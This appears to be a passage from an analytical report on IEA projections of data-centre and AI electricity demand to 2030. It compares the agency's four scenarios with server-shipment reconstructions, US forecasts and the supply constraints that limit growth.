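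The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025. Growth of 3% added about 830 TWh to it, and data centres were responsible for about 8% of that. They used 1.7% of the total. (The IEA's other figure, slightly more than 1.5%, implies a world total nearer 31,000 TWh. The larger total may include electricity lost on the way to customers.)

### What companies report

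Nobody meters the world's data centres as a group, so the 485 TWh figure is an estimate. Companies' annual reports are the nearest thing to a measurement. The IEA added up the figures for Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and found that they used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the total for all data centres. This was 20% more than they used in 2023.

Amazon doesn't publish its electricity use, so the IEA inferred its share of the 110 TWh from water-use figures, presumably by dividing the water its data centres consumed by the amount they need per unit of electricity. The other three companies report their electricity use, but only as totals that cover search, email, video and rented computing as well as AI. None of the four had reported figures for 2025 when the IEA published its estimates in April 2026.

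The figures for AI-focused data centres rely on modelling more than any of the others. Researchers can use companies' reports to check whether the IEA's total for all data centres is roughly right, but not whether 155 TWh is the right share for AI.

### From server deliveries to terawatt-hours

The IEA's model calculates electricity use from the stock of servers in service. Its projection of that stock for the next five years is based on the IT industry's shipment forecasts, mainly from the research firm Omdia.

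The most important input is the number of accelerators. In the IEA's central forecast, yearly shipments rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, and by 2030 manufacturers are adding around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year. The 20 GW excludes cooling and ordinary servers.

A rough reconstruction shows how these inputs lead to a total. If the power per accelerator stayed the same, shipments of 20 GW in 2030 would imply about 9 GW in 2025. With steady growth in between, manufacturers would ship about 75 GW from 2026 to 2030. The servers shipped during 2030 would run for half of that year on average, which leaves the equivalent of 65 GW running all year. Using de Vries-Gao's assumptions of 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2:

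65 GW × 0.65 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 440 TWh

The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use around 465 TWh in 2030. The reconstruction gives a similar figure, although it leaves out older servers and the ordinary equipment in the same buildings.

But the result depends heavily on the timing of deliveries. The IEA says the limit on memory supply, about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, is broadly in line with its central forecast, which suggests that deliveries rise quickly and then level off. If they reached 20 GW in 2027 and stayed there, the same calculation would give nearly 580 TWh. It would give 465 TWh only if the servers ran at about 52% of full power instead of 65%. Operators don't publish utilisation, so outsiders can't tell which percentage is closer.

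### The four cases

The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI set out four cases, and the agency kept them in its April 2026 update.

| Case | What the IEA assumes | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | People and companies adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and grid operators gradually clear the bottlenecks | about 1,250 TWh | over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Investment, adoption and supply limits follow current trends | about 950 TWh | about 1,200 TWh |
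| High Efficiency | Demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case, but models and the way companies run them use less energy | between Headwinds and Base | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Adoption is slower, investors earn less than they hoped, and local constraints delay construction | just under 700 TWh | about 700 TWh |

Only the Base figure for 2030 comes from the 2026 update. The others come from the 2025 report, in which data centres' consumption triples between 2024 and 2030 in the Lift-Off Case. In the update, the IEA says Lift-Off now looks closer to the Base Case in the near term because supply is tight. It also expects the two lower cases to diverge from the Base Case somewhat later than it had thought, because investment is strong and agents are spreading. The range for 2030 is therefore probably narrower than in the table. The range widens after 2030, and the IEA says consumption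 could exceed even the Lift-Off path.

In the Base Case, data centres' electricity use grows from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 14% a year, compared with 17% in 2025. Use by AI-focused data centres triples over the same period, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would reach nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030, more than the Base Case total for all data centres worldwide.

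Other data centres account for about a third of the growth in the Base Case. Their electricity use rises from about 330 TWh in 2025 to 485 TWh in 2030, which is what the whole sector used in 2025.

The High Efficiency Case includes running more models on phones and other devices near the user, known as edge computing. This would lower the data-centre total, but higher household electricity use, which the IEA's data-centre count doesn't include, would offset part of the saving.

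The IEA's Base forecast has been stable so far. In April 2025 the agency expected 945 TWh in 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later it expected 950 TWh. In November 2026 it expected roughly 1,000 TWh in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026).

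The November figure comes from a different exercise, the Stated Policies Scenario, which covers the whole energy system and includes firmly developed government policies even if they aren't yet in force. Evans (2026), in the climate website Carbon Brief, reports that the Outlook's main scenarios changed little from the year before. The difference between 950 TWh and a rounded 1,000 TWh may therefore reflect a small upward revision or hardly any. Reaching 1,000 TWh would take growth of about 16% a year.

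At that level data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects world consumption to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. (The 28,600 TWh given above for 2025 is a later estimate.) In the Base Case, data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of the increase. The rest comes from factories, vehicles, air conditioners and other uses.

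### Higher forecasts for the United States

Many forecasts are in gigawatts of capacity and don't say how much electricity the capacity will use. The conversion is

TWh per year = GW × 8.76 × share of capacity in use

Epoch AI's trend puts US AI data centres at about 100 GW by the end of the decade. They would use 570 TWh a year at 65% of capacity, or 420 TWh at 48%, the average for all data centres in 2025. The IEA's Base Case projects 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres worldwide. Epoch AI's trend and the Base Case can both be right only if American sites run well below capacity and other countries build very little.

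Epoch AI's trend is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast for total American electricity use. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts growth of close to 2% a year to 2030. The country uses roughly 4,000 TWh a year, so that would add about 420 TWh to annual use in five years for all purposes, including cars and heat pumps. AI data centres would need nearly all of that increase, or more, to follow the trend.

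The difference arises mainly because extrapolating a trend assumes that growth continues at its recent rate, while the IEA's model caps growth at what manufacturers expect to ship. Trends in AI have often exceeded cautious forecasts, and de Vries's 2023 projection from server sales was too low as an estimate of all AI electricity use. But capacity depends on transformers, turbines and memory chips, so it can't keep growing at the recent rate for long if their makers can't expand production as quickly.

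In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres of all kinds used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. It assumed that they would run at half of their capacity, so this range corresponds to a capacity of 74 to 132 GW. If data centre use worldwide grew steadily to the level in the IEA's Base Case for 2030, it would be about 725 TWh in 2028. The top of the laboratory's range would then leave about 145 TWh for all other countries, which is very unlikely because they already used more than that in 2023. The bottom of the range fits the Base Case easily.

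### What holds growth back

Memory is the tightest limit until at least late 2027. Each generation of accelerators needs more high-bandwidth memory. A leading GPU system had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. This memory also takes three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose roughly tenfold, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new memory factory takes about two years to get running, so one approved in 2026 will add little supply before 2028.

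The war in the Middle East has also caused a shortage of helium, which chipmakers use to cool their equipment and keep it free of contamination. No substitute works as well for advanced chips. Before the war, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, and the chip industries of Taiwan and South Korea bought more than half of theirs from the Gulf. The IEA reports that manufacturers have been coping by using stocks and other suppliers, but it hasn't estimated how much the shortage might reduce chip production.

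Buyers wait longer for electrical equipment than for chips. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive and a gas turbine around five, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. In many places a new data centre waits five to ten years for a grid connection. Some American developers plan to avoid the wait by building their own gas plants on site. They must compete for the same turbines, and because the power draw of AI servers varies widely, they have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Satellite images suggest that land clearing or construction has begun at only about a fifth of these projects. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas might power data centres by 2030.

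Money is the limit that could change fastest. An advanced AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. The IEA's forecast implies investment of $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, which would buy 78 to 98 GW at that price. This is close to the reconstruction above, which has 75 GW of servers before cooling is added.

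Large technology companies and newer firms that rent out AI computing have announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026. That will use almost all the cash the largest companies generate, so they need to borrow, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. The market value of the largest cloud companies rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025 and then stalled, while the newer computing-rental firms lost almost all their gains. If lenders became as cautious as shareholders, construction could slow within a year or two, long before factories or grid operators could respond.

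Local opponents also blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. In China, officials including the president have warned against overbuilding, and developers have cancelled many projects.

### Why project queues overstate demand

Texas has the best public data on data centres waiting for electricity. Its grid operator, ERCOT, had 63 GW of large users in its connection queue in December 2024, about three quarters of them data centres. Four months later the queue had reached 130 GW, and by January 2026 it was over 230 GW. The highest demand the Texas grid has ever met is 85 GW.

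The Texas queue has twice the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025. If developers built everything in it and ran it at 48% of capacity, Texas would use another 970 TWh a year, about as much as the IEA expects the world's data centres to use in 2030. But manufacturers couldn't supply enough servers. Data centres make up three quarters of the queue, and filling them would take the world's entire output of AI servers for about seven years, at 25 GW a year.

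Much of the Texas queue consists of requests for projects at an early stage. Developers also ask for larger connections than they need at first, because they fill buildings with servers gradually. Regulators in several places now require more money up front and proof that a project is ready, which should remove some speculative requests. For now, the IEA considers project pipelines alone an unreliable guide to future demand.

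About 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In the Middle East, planned gigawatt-scale sites would have about ten times the capacity of all the region's existing data centres, so cancelling one site could overturn a regional forecast.

Construction is better evidence than applications. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the November *Outlook*, reports that the IEA now uses satellite images to follow 93 large data centres dedicated to AI, whose capacity has grown tenfold in two years. According to the summary, fewer than 100 such projects would together need about 50 GW. At 65% of capacity, they would use 285 TWh a year, compared with the 310 TWh that AI-focused data centres add in the Base Case. The large projects already known would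 therefore account for most of that growth if companies finish them and fill them with servers.

### What the scenarios can show about chatbots

The IEA's scenarios are based on forecasts of servers, and shipment records don't show what a server is used for. The 465 TWh figure would therefore be the same whether chatbots used 1% or half of that electricity.

Text chat, as estimated from queries, is too small to show up in the scenarios. At late 2026 volumes, all chatbots together probably use about 1.8 to 3.7 TWh a year for text. If that grew by 40% a year until 2030, the rate of message growth in Garland and Heneghan's university scenario, it would reach 7 to 14 TWh, or 1.5% to 3% of what AI-focused data centres use in the Base Case. Doubling or removing that amount would change the forecast far less than the assumption about when servers arrive, which made a difference of 140 TWh to the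 earlier reconstruction.

Agents inside chatbots could use a noticeable amount of electricity. Thirty billion queries a day at an average of 5 Wh each would use 55 TWh a year, about 12% of the Base Case figure for AI-focused data centres. But the IEA's total does not separate chatbots from other uses of those servers, such as writing software for businesses.

While the memory shortage lasts, a surge in chatbot use mostly takes computing away from other work or makes users wait. After the shortage ends, more demand from chatbots could lead companies to order more servers, which would strengthen the link between chatbot growth and total electricity use. How much depends on how many servers companies would have ordered anyway.

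### Figures that would tell the cases apart

If each case grew at a steady rate from 2025, the yearly totals would be roughly as follows. High Efficiency would lie between the last two rows.

| Case | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 585 TWh | 855 TWh | 1,250 TWh |
| Base | 555 TWh | 725 TWh | 950 TWh |
| Headwinds | 520 TWh | 605 TWh | 700 TWh |

The total for 2026 won't do much to show which scenario is right. Lift-Off and Base differ by only about 30 TWh that year, or 5%, and estimates of the world total have been less certain than that. Spending on data centres is rising by 75%, so growth may also come early in every scenario. By 2028 the gap between Lift-Off and Base is 130 TWh, which should be large enough to detect with a careful estimate.

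The best check on the IEA's model is the electricity use reported by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. If their use grew at the IEA's rate for the whole sector, they used about 129 TWh in 2025. A total well below that would suggest that the IEA assumed servers run at a higher load than they do. The check would be much better if Amazon published its electricity use.

If the capacity of accelerated servers shipped each year approaches 20 GW and then stays near it, that would fit the Base Case. Shipments well above 25 GW a year after 2027, together with shorter waits for grid connections, would point to Lift-Off. Cuts in the companies' spending plans would point to Headwinds, and they would appear a year or more before the electricity figures.

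High Efficiency and Headwinds are harder to tell apart because both lead to low electricity use, but they differ in how much people use AI. If queries and tokens kept rising as fast as in the Base Case while electricity use fell behind, the explanation would be efficiency, whereas a slowdown in both would point to weak demand. Distinguishing the two scenarios therefore requires up-to-date counts of messages and tokens as well as electricity totals.
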